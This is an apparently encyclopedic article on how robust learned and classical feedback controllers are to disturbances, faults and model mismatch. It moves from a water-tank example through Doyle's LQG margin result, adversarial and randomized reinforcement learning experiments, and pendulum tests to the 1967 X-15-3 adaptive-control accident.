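# Robustness of learned controllers to disturbances and unexpected events in physical systems

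## Feedback control, learned policies and unexpected events

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system in a desired condition by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the regulators in a chemical works. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a robot, an aircraft, a power grid or a reactor. For most of the field's history, people worked out the controller's rule by hand from equations that describe the plant. A learned controller gets its rule from data. A computer adjusts a neural network over many trials or recorded examples until the network's outputs control the plant as intended. The resulting rule, which turns each observation of the plant into an action, is called the policy.

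Nominal performance is how well a controller does when the plant behaves as it did in design or training. Good performance is harder to achieve when something disturbs the plant, a part breaks, or an event occurs that the design and training data did not include. A controller is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable over a stated set of such changes. The set has to be stated because no controller is robust to everything. A tank of water can illustrate most of the difficulty.

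### The feedback loop

A pump fills the tank, and the water drains out through a valve at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, the controller compares the reading with a target and sets the pump's voltage, the level moves, and the sensor measures again. This circle is the feedback loop. To design for it, engineers write down a model of the plant:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t); θ)

At time step t, the state x(t) is the water level, the input u(t) is the pump voltage, and the disturbance w(t) is whatever outside influences add or remove. The parameters θ describe this particular tank and pump. The function f combines all of these into the level at the next step. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), uses almost the same formula for quadrotors, robot arms and ground vehicles.

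For a single tank, f comes straight from physics:

x(t+1) = x(t) + Δ · (k · u(t) − a · √(2g · x(t)) + w(t))

Here Δ is the length of a time step, k is the rate at which one volt raises the level, a is the area of the outlet divided by the area of the tank, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The square root appears because water leaves faster when the level is higher. Together, k and a make up θ. With a constant voltage and no disturbance, the level settles where inflow equals outflow, at (k · u / a)² / (2g). If the pump loses half its strength, the level therefore settles at a quarter of its former height.

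Nobody knows k and a exactly for a real tank, so the model differs from the real plant. This difference is called model mismatch. In *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) used a laboratory rig of two tanks, the upper draining into the lower. They assumed only that k lay between 0.07 and 0.17 and each outlet ratio between 0.0015 and 0.0024. Across those ranges, the same fixed voltage would settle the lower tank at heights that differ by a factor of up to fifteen.

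Feedback removes much of this sensitivity. The simplest version, a proportional controller, sets the voltage in proportion to the error, which is the target minus the measured level. The level settles slightly below the target, because at zero error the pump would stop. The usual fix is to add up the errors over time and also raise the voltage as this total grows. The total keeps growing until the error is zero, whatever the values of k and a.

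### Learning the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy begins with more or less random actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high total reward become more likely. For the tanks, Zhang and colleagues used the negative squared distance between level and target as the reward. Imitation learning replaces this trial and error with recordings of what a skilled operator or an existing controller did in each situation, and engineers train the network to give the same output.

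Most reinforcement learning for physical plants takes place in a simulator because random actions can damage equipment and training takes many trials. The tank policies trained for 400,000 steps of two seconds each, which would have taken more than nine days of pumping on the real rig.

When the team trained a network on one simulated tank, the network's output did not depend on the accumulated error, even though that was one of its inputs. A single known tank has an exact voltage for every target, so the network could do well in training without using the accumulated error. Such a policy scores very well on the tank it trained on but cannot correct itself on another. To fix this, the team drew new values of k and a for every training run, a method known as domain randomization. No fixed table of voltages works for all those tanks, and the policy came to rely on the accumulated error.

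The policies then ran on the real rig without further training. Unlike the simulation, the rig had noisy sensors and tanks that could overflow. When the upper tank overflowed, part of the water fell into the lower one, as *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) describes for the same kind of rig. The policies held the level at every target. They also held it after the experimenters opened a switch that let water leak from the upper tank, which none of the simulations had included.

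This is good evidence about model mismatch, but it comes from one rig, and the team stress that a conventional controller could manage the tanks well. The leak was also an easy test, because losing water raises the accumulated error, which makes the pump run harder. Other unexpected events do not push the system in a direction the loop can correct.

### What can go wrong with the tank

Suppose heavy rain sends extra water into the tank through a side pipe. This surge is a disturbance, which the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines as "an unknown (and uncontrolled) input acting on a system". Only w(t) changes in the formula. The tank, pump and valve stay the same, and the disturbance ends when the rain stops.

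As a pump wears, θ changes. Each month a volt moves a little less water, and the controller compensates by raising the voltage. The level stays on target until the voltage reaches its maximum, so anyone who watches only the level won't notice the wear until the water starts to fall. Blanke, Frei and colleagues (2000) warn in *What is Fault-Tolerant Control?* that feedback can hide a defect until failure is inevitable.

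If the outlet valve sticks shut, the plant has a fault. The outflow term disappears from the equation, which changes f itself, and the controller can raise the level but can no longer lower it. IFAC defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of at least one property of the system from its usual condition, and a failure as the permanent loss of a required function. By this definition, the worn pump also becomes a fault once its deviation exceeds the chosen tolerance.

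Suppose a mechanic services this tank and its neighbour and accidentally swaps their sensor lines. Every part still works, but the controller now receives the neighbour's level. If that level is low, the controller pumps more water into its own tank, but the reading does not respond. The accumulated error, which helped the policies compensate for the leak, now keeps growing and drives the pump until the tank overflows.

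The model does not cover a swapped line. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes two typical assumptions: the disturbance never exceeds a known bound, and each reading is the true state plus random noise of known size. A swapped line violates the second assumption because the reading is unrelated to the true level.

A learned policy still produces an output in situations it did not encounter in training, and there may be no good reason for that output. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, trained a policy to switch heaters on and off in a simulated cooling loop with two legs, then mapped its choices across all temperatures. Where one leg was far hotter than the other, the policy turned every heater on. The physics of the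 loop rules out such differences, so the policy was never penalised for this choice in training. The team consider the choice arguably harmless, but a broken sensor could report such a difference.

### Robust, adaptive and fault-tolerant control

Blanke and colleagues sort the possible answers by what the designer assumes is known about the plant's parameters and structure (which parts act on which).

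Robust control uses one fixed controller that works for a whole set of parameter values, such as pump strengths from 60% to 100% of the original. The controller's margin is how far a parameter can drift before the loop becomes unstable. Because the design must suit the worst pump in the set, it is cautious and usually performs poorly on an ordinary one, as Brunke and colleagues note. The tank policies count as robust control because their networks stayed fixed after training.

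An adaptive controller compares the voltage it applied with the rise in level that followed, estimates the pump's present strength and retunes itself to match. This suits wear, but the designer has to know beforehand what form changes in the plant can take. Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to fit the latest measurements too closely, and that there is no general guarantee that their estimates reach the true values.

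Fault-tolerant control deals with changes of structure. A diagnostic program detects and identifies the fault, and the control system then adjusts to it. The system may keep the same sensors and actuators and change only its settings, which Blanke and colleagues call accommodation. Or it may use other equipment, such as a second drain when the first valve sticks, which they call reconfiguration. Some engineers use the term "fault-tolerant control" more broadly. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025), a paper on drones, distinguishes this active approach from a passive one that needs neither diagnosis nor reconfiguration. Passive fault tolerance is in effect robust control with some faults added to the set of conditions the controller is designed to handle.

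Diagnosis takes time, and the old controller keeps running a plant it does not fit until the diagnosis is finished. Deliberately disturbing the plant can speed up diagnosis. A short pulse of the pump would expose the swapped sensor lines within seconds because the reading would not change. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that such test inputs can push the plant off target or towards its limits. Many existing methods of this kind also rely on engineers already knowing which faults to look for, so they help with stuck valves but do little for an event that nobody has listed.

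When no rearrangement can meet the original goal, the goal has to change, which Blanke and colleagues call supervision. They expect human operators to take part in the larger decisions. The supervisor may accept a lower level or a slower flow, or hand control to a fallback, which can be a simpler controller, a written procedure or a person. An automatic monitor can also switch to the fallback before the plant crosses a limit, which is known as runtime assurance. The last resort is to take the plant to a safe state, in which it can remain without harm.

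### When stopping is safe

Switching off the pump and letting the water tank drain is safe only if the rest of the site can do without the water. If an identical tank and controller supply cooling water to a furnace, the furnace will overheat when the tank is empty.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leads it to a safe state, and fail-operational if it continues after any single failure with the same goals and performance. Fail-operational systems are expensive because they normally need duplicate hardware. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, so its essential controls need to be close to fail-operational.

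Montana and colleagues modelled a submarine reactor. If a coolant pump fails, the standard response is to drop the control rods and shut the reactor down, which protects the reactor but creates a hazard for the vessel as a whole. The team therefore trained their policy to keep the reactor running at reduced power. Water still circulates through the loop without the pump because hot water rises and cool water sinks.

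Whether a stop is safe also depends on when it happens. A robot arm that halts while holding a heavy load over a walkway still endangers the people below. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises industrial teams to define the approved ways out of each action and to test them by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random moments.

### Measuring robustness

Engineers can measure or estimate any controller's average performance, its worst performance over a stated set of conditions, and the probability that the plant leaves its safe region.

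Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward. In the reactor study, the policy earned one point for every heater that was on, minus a fixed penalty for each step when the temperature was over the limit. The reward therefore combined safety and output in one sum, and the size of the penalty determined how much overheating a given amount of extra power could outweigh.

Testers measure the worst case by searching for the most harmful condition in the set. Montana and colleagues trained a policy with temperature readings that were wrong by up to 1 kelvin, choosing the errors that made the best action least certain. In simulated tests, the policy still kept the temperature below the limit, after an initial transient, when the errors reached 4 kelvin, but it failed with much larger errors. The result is useful because it quantifies the error the policy tolerated, but it covers only sensor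 errors.

The designer must judge what range of disturbances to allow for. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) builds on the idea of a safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of control actions keeps the plant within its limits under any disturbance in the stated range. For the tank, these are the levels from which the controller can still prevent an overflow. Allowing for very large surges lowers the highest safe level and leaves much of the tank unused, but if the range includes only small surges, the guarantee may not cover a real storm.

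Designers usually set a limit on the probability of leaving the safe region. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) states this requirement as P(c(x, u) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α, where c is non-negative as long as the plant is within its limits and α is the accepted risk. How strict such a requirement is depends on the period the probability refers to. A requirement of 99.9% at every two-second step permits an average of about 14 steps outside the limits in an eight-hour shift.

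The three quantities can differ widely, as this example with invented numbers shows. Two controllers hold the liquid level in a tank at 50 cm, and the tank's rim is at 100 cm.

| Invented figures | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from target | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Highest level in any surge of up to 20%, outlet clear | 62 cm | 58 cm |
| Chance of an overflow in one eight-hour shift | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

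Controller B is more precise than A in 99 shifts out of 100, with an average error of 1.8 cm. In the remaining shift, a surge coincides with a partly blocked outlet, the error averages 21.8 cm, and the tank overflows. B's overall average error is still 2.0 cm. B also does better than A in the worst-case test, because that test did not include blocked outlets. With three shifts a day, the tank would overflow about once a month under B and about once in nine years under A. An engineer who tried B for 100 shifts would have a 37% chance of seeing no overflow.

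## An optimal controller with almost no margin for error

The two hypothetical tank controllers had the same average error, but one overflowed a hundred times as often as the other. Even a provably optimal controller, meaning one with the lowest possible average cost, may have a weakness that the average hides. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) describes a plant with two state variables whose optimal controller can lose stability when the actuator is one per cent stronger than the designer assumed. Reinforcement learning usually optimizes an average too, so learned policies can have the same weakness.

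### Gain margin with every state measured

Suppose a designer assumes that one volt makes a pump deliver one litre a minute, but the real pump delivers m litres. The gain margin is the range of m over which the control loop stays stable, meaning that the system settles again after a disturbance. If the pump or other actuator is too strong, the controller overcorrects, and each overcorrection calls for a larger one in the opposite direction. An actuator that is too weak may fail to stabilise a system that is unstable without control, such as an upright pole on a cart.

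The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard optimal design for linear plants. It minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q weights deviation of the state x from its target and R weights the control effort u. The solution is a fixed rule, u = −Kx, which requires measuring every component of x. In continuous time and with one actuator, the loop stays stable at any actuator strength above half the assumed value. This guarantee holds for any linear plant and any weights that meet the standard conditions, as the course page *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains.

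Doyle's plant has one actuator and a random disturbance w that pushes both states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m · u + w

Without control, both states grow exponentially. If the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the LQR rule is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with a regulator gain of f = 2 + √(4 + q). Putting this rule into the equations gives the characteristic polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, where m is the factor that scales the actuator's strength. The loop is therefore stable exactly when m is greater than 2/f. For f = 10 the limit is 0.2, so the loop stays stable even if the actuator loses almost four fifths of its strength or becomes stronger by any factor.

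Most learned policies run on digital computers, which act at intervals, and the guarantee does not hold in discrete time. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis et al., 2026) gives a two-state, discrete-time plant whose LQR controller tolerates actuator strength above the expected value only by a fraction less than 2√r, where r is the penalty weight on control effort. At r = 0.0001, the tolerated excess is less than 2%, even though the controller measures both states perfectly.

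### One noisy sensor

In Doyle's example, a single sensor measures x₁ with some noise, and the controller has to estimate x₂. The standard tool is a Kalman filter, which simulates the plant alongside the real one. It continuously compares the predicted measurement with the real one and corrects its estimates in proportion to the difference. In this plant the filter gain is the same for both states, d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the disturbance w. Feeding the estimates into the LQR rule gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

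The filter's model of the plant assumes a particular actuator strength. When the real actuator is slightly stronger, the plant moves further than the model predicts. The filter corrects both state estimates equally, because w always pushes both states together, but the actuator error enters through x₂ alone. The corrected estimate is therefore wrong, and the controller's next command, which is based on it, feeds the error back into the loop, where the regulator gain and the filter gain both amplify it.

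Doyle found that a stable loop has to satisfy two inequalities:

1 + (1 − m) · d · f > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) · d · f > 0

With d = f = 10, which corresponds to q = σ = 60, the inequalities require m to lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator one per cent stronger than assumed therefore brings the loop to the edge of instability, whereas with the same regulator gain and both states measurable, the loop stayed stable however much stronger the actuator was. The inequalities are necessary for stability but not sufficient, and a full stability test for these gains raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one at 1.01.

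As q or σ grows, the permitted excess in actuator strength, 1/(d · f), shrinks towards zero. Doyle's abstract on the guaranteed margins of LQG controllers reads "There are none." Engineers had often regarded a small penalty on control effort and a large assumed disturbance as ways to make a design less sensitive, but on this plant both make it more sensitive. The opposite choices help little, because d and f never fall below 4, so no weights allow an actuator more than 6.25% too strong.

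The plant is not especially hard to control. A conventional controller that acts on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change can use the same single sensor and keep the loop stable for every m above about one third. The loop is fragile because the cost function does not include tolerance and the disturbance is unusual. If w entered only where the actuator acts, a designer could recover most of the LQR margins by designing the filter for a disturbance far stronger than the real one. With q = 1, raising the assumed σ from 1 to one million widens the stable range of m from 0.91–1.08 to 0.52–6.05. Doyle's note already suggested fictitious noise as a promising remedy.

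### Policy search finds a similar controller

Doyle's designer knew the plant's equations. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an algorithm that searches for a controller using only reward would run into the same problem. They converted Doyle's plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds and chose weights that left the LQG controller stable only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then replaced the LQG formula with a policy that had four adjustable numbers. The search started from 30,000 random settings of those numbers and took 100 steps towards higher reward from each. They calculated the reward and its gradient exactly, which is equivalent to having unlimited simulated data, so unlucky sampling cannot explain the result.

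The best policy's objective value was 8.3% above the minimum, and the policy was stable for m between 0.9633 and 1.0109. The search had come close to the LQG controller, and an actuator 1.1% too strong would still destabilise the loop. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such a policy could work in simulation but fail on the real plant. It could also work on the robot it was trained on but fail on another from the same production line.

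Their other example was a simplified flexible aircraft, for which 25 searches found policies with costs between 4% and 18% above the optimum. The gain error that these policies could tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%. An engineer who saw only the rewards would have had little warning of this difference.

Training with stronger random disturbances reduces the margin on Doyle's plant. The disturbance w does not depend on the controller's commands, whereas an actuator error grows with the command and so feeds back on itself. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied the commands in training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b up to 0.4, which is domain randomization of a single parameter. On both plants, increasing b widened the margin but worsened nominal performance, so a designer can use b to trade one for the other. However, sampling factors at random does not prove that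 the loop is stable at every actuator strength in the range.

When a control problem is fragile, learning a near-optimal controller can take a lot of data. Lee and colleagues proved a lower limit on how far any learning algorithm must fall short of the optimal LQG controller after N recorded trials. On a plant modelled on Doyle's, this limit is proportional to 1/(N · σ^(3/2)), where σ now stands for both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. A better sensor can therefore make learning harder. If σ becomes 100 times smaller, the algorithm needs about 1,000 times as much data to come equally close to the optimal controller, even though that controller's LQG cost hardly changes.

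Lee and colleagues call this example contrived, but they add that similar sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. Their analysis assumes the true plant belongs to the family of models the learner considers. If the learner has fixed one actuator coefficient at a slightly wrong value, part of the excess cost remains no matter how much data it collects.

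### Designing for the worst case

Venkataraman and Seiler's training averages over many actuator strengths, so a policy can still do badly at one of them if it does well at the rest. Worst-case design puts a minimum in place of that average:

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒫 of E[ Σ γᵗ r(x(t), u(t)) ]

π is the policy, r is the reward, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. P is one possible plant, written as the probabilities of each next state, and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, which contains every plant the designer considers plausible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents the formula as a game. The designer chooses a policy, then an adversary, often called nature, picks the plant in 𝒫 that gives that policy its lowest return. The solution is the policy with the highest guaranteed return over the set. If 𝒫 contained every m from 0.9 to 1.1, the LQG controller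 with d = f = 10 would have a worse guaranteed return than any controller that stayed stable over that whole range, because its cost would grow without limit at m = 1.1.

Control engineers developed a version of this idea, H-infinity control, in the decades after Doyle's note. It deals with how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances of different frequencies. LQG control in effect minimises a root-mean-square average of the amplification over all frequencies. The H-infinity norm is its largest value at any frequency:

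‖G‖∞ = max over ω of ‖G(e^{jω})‖

G describes how the closed loop turns disturbances into errors, and ω is the frequency. A narrow peak adds little to the average but determines the maximum. In the game that corresponds to this norm, the adversary picks the disturbance that the loop amplifies most, and the designer picks the controller to keep that amplification low.

The small-gain theorem provides the link to the gain margin. If the command in a stable loop is never more than γ∞ times as large as the disturbance at the actuator, the loop remains stable for every relative error in actuator strength below 1/γ∞. In Doyle's loop with d = f = 10, a steady push at the actuator produces a command 100 times as large. The theorem can therefore guarantee a tolerance of at most one per cent, which matches the upper limit of 1.01. H-infinity design can lower γ∞, but it usually raises the average cost.

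For neural networks there is generally no formula for the worst case, so engineers train the adversary as well. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) describes it as one network learning the task while another learns which forces destabilise the first. A 2020 variant, RAP, trains the policy against a population of adversaries, because a policy trained against only one can remain vulnerable to a new one. In other settings the adversary does different damage, such as cutting lines in a power grid. A trained adversary may still miss the worst disturbance in the set, because it is only a search procedure.

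### How large the set should be

As with the range of surges for the tank, a small set 𝒫 may leave out real dangers, while a large one makes the controller overcautious. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows how extreme this caution can become. It measures the size of the set by δ, the largest permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) from the nominal plant. Once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition in the nominal model, the best policy is the one that prepares for the worst possible next state at every step, however unlikely that state is. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a thousand, this happens at δ = 6.9. A transition to which the nominal model gives zero probability stays outside the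 set at any value of δ, so even an overcautious controller can be unprepared for an unforeseen event.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) mentions two partial answers to the criticism of overcaution. The first, from early work, blends the nominal objective with the worst-case one, so that performance in ordinary operation also counts. The second uses uncertainty sets that couple the adversary's choices. Without coupling, the adversary could make the tank's pump weak when the water is low and strong when it is high, although a real pump has one strength at a time. Coupling removes such impossible combinations but keeps the plausible plants in the set.

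The designer can also estimate the set from data instead of guessing it. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) fits a linear model of the plant, bounds the H-infinity norm of the model's error, and designs an LQG controller robust to errors up to that size. The set shrinks as the designer collects more data. The method requires a plant that is stable without control, so it does not apply to Doyle's example. Data from normal operation also cannot bound the effect of a fault that has not yet happened.

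### Trained adversaries on a simulated cart-pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) examined whether training for robustness helps in practice. It compared four algorithms on safe-control-gym, an open-source set of simulated plants from the University of Toronto. The main task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Two of the algorithms, PPO and SAC, are general-purpose reinforcement learning methods, while the other two, RARL and RAP, train against adversaries. Apart from those adversaries, training included no injected disturbances. The researchers then added noise, sudden steps, short impulses and repeating waves to the policy's actions, to its observations, or to the pole itself as an outside force.

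The policies coped best with disturbed actions. PPO kept almost its full score when a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart. Disturbed observations and outside forces on the pole usually made the policies fail much sooner, although observation errors that lasted only two time steps did little harm even when they were very large. This may be because the controller can observe and correct the effect of an unwanted push on the cart, while a false reading makes the correction itself wrong. The result does not contradict Doyle's, because these policies observed all four states of the cart and pole, and the test added a force to the action without changing the actuator's strength.

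RARL and RAP did not consistently do much better than PPO and SAC. Adding white noise during training seldom helped either, and noise in the observations reduced the score almost to zero. Glossop notes that SAC sometimes appeared to do well under strong disturbances because the scoring formula divides the reward by the length of the run, and SAC dropped the pole quickly.

The results are less uniform in the supplementary experiments, which used root-mean-square error instead. The table shows results for ordinary PPO, RARL with a fairly strong adversary, and PPO trained over a very wide range of pole lengths and masses. Lower values are better. The ranges for ordinary PPO come from separate experiments.

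| Test on the cart-pole | Ordinary PPO | RARL, adversary scale 0.5 | PPO with widest randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.18–0.22 | 2.98 | 0.28 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.1–20.6 | 8.08 | 1.51 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3–17.6 | 5.79 | 0.18 |

The strong adversary more than halved the error under taps, but it made the error on the undisturbed plant about fourteen times as large. A much weaker adversary harmed performance on the undisturbed plant less but gave little protection. Randomization was better than both on this task and made performance on the undisturbed plant only slightly worse. But on a simulated quadrotor, its advantage mostly disappeared, and the policy trained with randomization was less accurate than ordinary PPO. Glossop and colleagues suspect that randomization ranges are harder to choose for a more complex plant.

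### Pendulums outside the simulator

All of those tests took place in simulation. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies to balance a real pendulum on a cart. One learned from a simplified linear model without friction, and the other from a detailed model of the laboratory rig. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation. When the researchers ran the policy from the simplified model in the detailed simulator, it behaved much the same as before, except that the cart swung slightly farther.

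On the real rig, the policy trained on the simplified model lost control in three of five attempts and shook continually in the other two, even though nobody touched the pendulum. The policy trained on the detailed model recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Xu and Tran then ran both policies in the detailed simulator from 80,979 starting conditions. The simplified-model policy succeeded from about 20% of them and the detailed-model policy from about 57%. The sample favoured conditions that at least one controller had handled before, so these percentages are useful only as a comparison. They still show a weakness that was barely visible in the single simulated run.

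A detailed model was not enough for the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from its hanging position. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) report that their first policy worked in a noise-free simulation but broke the cart's plastic wheels after about two seconds in the laboratory. It had switched the motor voltage from one extreme almost to the other within a few hundredths of a second. The same violent switching appeared in simulation when Xu and Tran added moderate noise.

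Xu and Tran next put a smoothing filter on the voltage and varied some of the model's parameters in training. Only the policy trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5% worked on the rig. Policies trained with four parameters, or all of them, varied by up to 10% failed. This fits the warning about sets that are too large but not the cart-pole table, where the widest range did best. The comparison is loose because they changed the number of parameters, the range and sometimes the training schedule together, and they describe their evidence as limited.

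A mismatch also matters more when the plant operates close to its limits. *Learning When to Act* (2026) combined learned policies with a runtime assurance monitor and changed the mass of the simulated plant. With a pendulum at 70% of its assumed mass, the monitor overrode the policy on about 30% of time steps on average, with wide variation between runs. The monitor's one-step prediction used the old mass and underestimated how fast the pendulum would swing. A simulated quadrotor with the same relative error in its mass used the fallback on at most 0.2% of steps. The quadrotor had a margin of 9 degrees before its safety limit, compared with 1.9 degrees for the pendulum.

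## The X-15-3 accident and controllers that adapt in flight

The tank and pendulum policies stayed fixed after training, whereas an adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. Engineers tried adaptive controllers on aircraft in the 1950s and 1960s. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft with an adaptive controller, broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

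### A gain that rises until the loop oscillates

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at an altitude of about 14 km. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power, sometimes beyond 100 km, and glided back to land. In dense air, one degree of tail deflection turned it sharply. Near the top of the climb, there was almost no air for the tail to push against, so small thrusters turned the aircraft instead. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. On the X-15-3, a Honeywell system called the MH-96 set the gains automatically, without measuring speed or air density.

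In roll, the position of the pilot's stick commanded a roll rate. A small circuit called the reference model turned this command into the response of an ideal aircraft, which approached the commanded rate with a time constant of a third of a second. The MH-96 compared the two rates and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference:

δ(t) = K · (p_m(t) − p(t))

Here p_m is the model's roll rate, p is the measured roll rate, δ is the deflection and K is the gain. If one degree of deflection changes the roll rate by L per second, K · L determines how quickly the aircraft follows the model. L is small in thin air, so K has to be large. In dense air, the same K makes the loop oscillate because the surfaces take time to move and each correction arrives late.

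To keep the gain K as high as possible without making the loop unstable, the MH-96 raised K until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed this rule from published descriptions. Their version filters the controller's output to keep only frequencies around half a cycle per second, where they expected instability to appear, and compares the size of the filtered signal with a fixed threshold.

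The method worked well for most of the programme. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes simulator tests in which pilots could still fly the aircraft after engineers had changed its aerodynamics so much that nobody could control it without the MH-96. In flight, one side of the tail once carried an experimental coating over a centimetre thick, with no effect on handling. Pilots preferred the MH-96 for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped the aircraft's swinging early in re-entry. They generally did not notice when its electronic components failed, because duplicate circuits and the changing gain compensated.

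However, the MH-96 set the gain using oscillation as an indirect sign of instability, and other things could imitate or hide that oscillation. Electrical noise and turbulence looked like oscillation and drove the gain down. At high altitude this also affected the thrusters, because the MH-96 used the gain to decide when to switch them on. Large, slow commands pushed the electronic signals to their maximum, which hid the small oscillations and let the gain rise past the safe value. On two flights this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail panels controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control had used up all their movement.

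The panels could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. A panel that swings smoothly back and forth every two seconds reaches that speed when it moves about 8 degrees either way. If the controller commands a faster movement, the panel falls behind, and the delay reinforces the oscillation. The result is a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that settles at a steady size.

### Flight 3-65

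Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The X-15-3 carried several experiments, including a moving probe, in a pod on the right wingtip, that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Management did not require environmental tests for equipment it did not consider "flight critical". At 10:31:07, one minute after launch and at an altitude of about 27 km, the probe's motor began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for the next two minutes and 46 seconds.

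At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched several of his readings to that computer and put his main attitude display into a precision mode. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:26 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers, which oppose unwanted rotation, had disengaged. The thrusters worked only intermittently, probably because noise had lowered the gain, and a low gain could disconnect them.

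Just after the peak, at about 80 km, Adams took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick. He did not correct the drift. Barshi and colleagues find that his inputs fit how the display worked in its normal mode, but it was still in precision mode. He also appears to have forgotten that the procedure required him to switch off the MH-96. At 10:33:39 he said the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said he was in a spin.

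After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive at about 36 km. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at full speed. According to NASA, the loss of damping and control let the violent motions from the spin continue. The X-15-3 broke up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

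### A control failure or a system failure

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they relied on a published account based on the radio transcript. They simulated the aircraft's motion in all six degrees of freedom and their reconstruction of the MH-96. In normal flight, the altitude error generally stayed below 1% of the peak altitude. They then modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight.

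The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading about 15 degrees off course, paused there near the peak, and then left its planned path in a rapid roll. The adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the accident, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. When the team replaced the MH-96 with their own controller and repeated the fault, the aircraft completed the flight almost as accurately as without the fault, although its actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

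The simulation does not support their broad conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulated fault was assumed, and it was of a kind their controller is designed to handle. It began once and stayed constant, whereas the real disturbance came through the electrical system and stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulated sensors always worked, and no pilot had to read them. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes more cautiously how events "might have led" to the crash.

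*The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA reanalysis by Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), used reconstructed flight data to study how failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues assign much of the responsibility to the people on the ground. The telemetry they received became erratic when the arcing started. One ground controller noticed that altitude and speed no longer agreed with radar, and another reported unusually large movements of the pitch and roll servos. But the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was on track and looking "real good". Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, ground control asked him to put the experiment away and turn on the camera.

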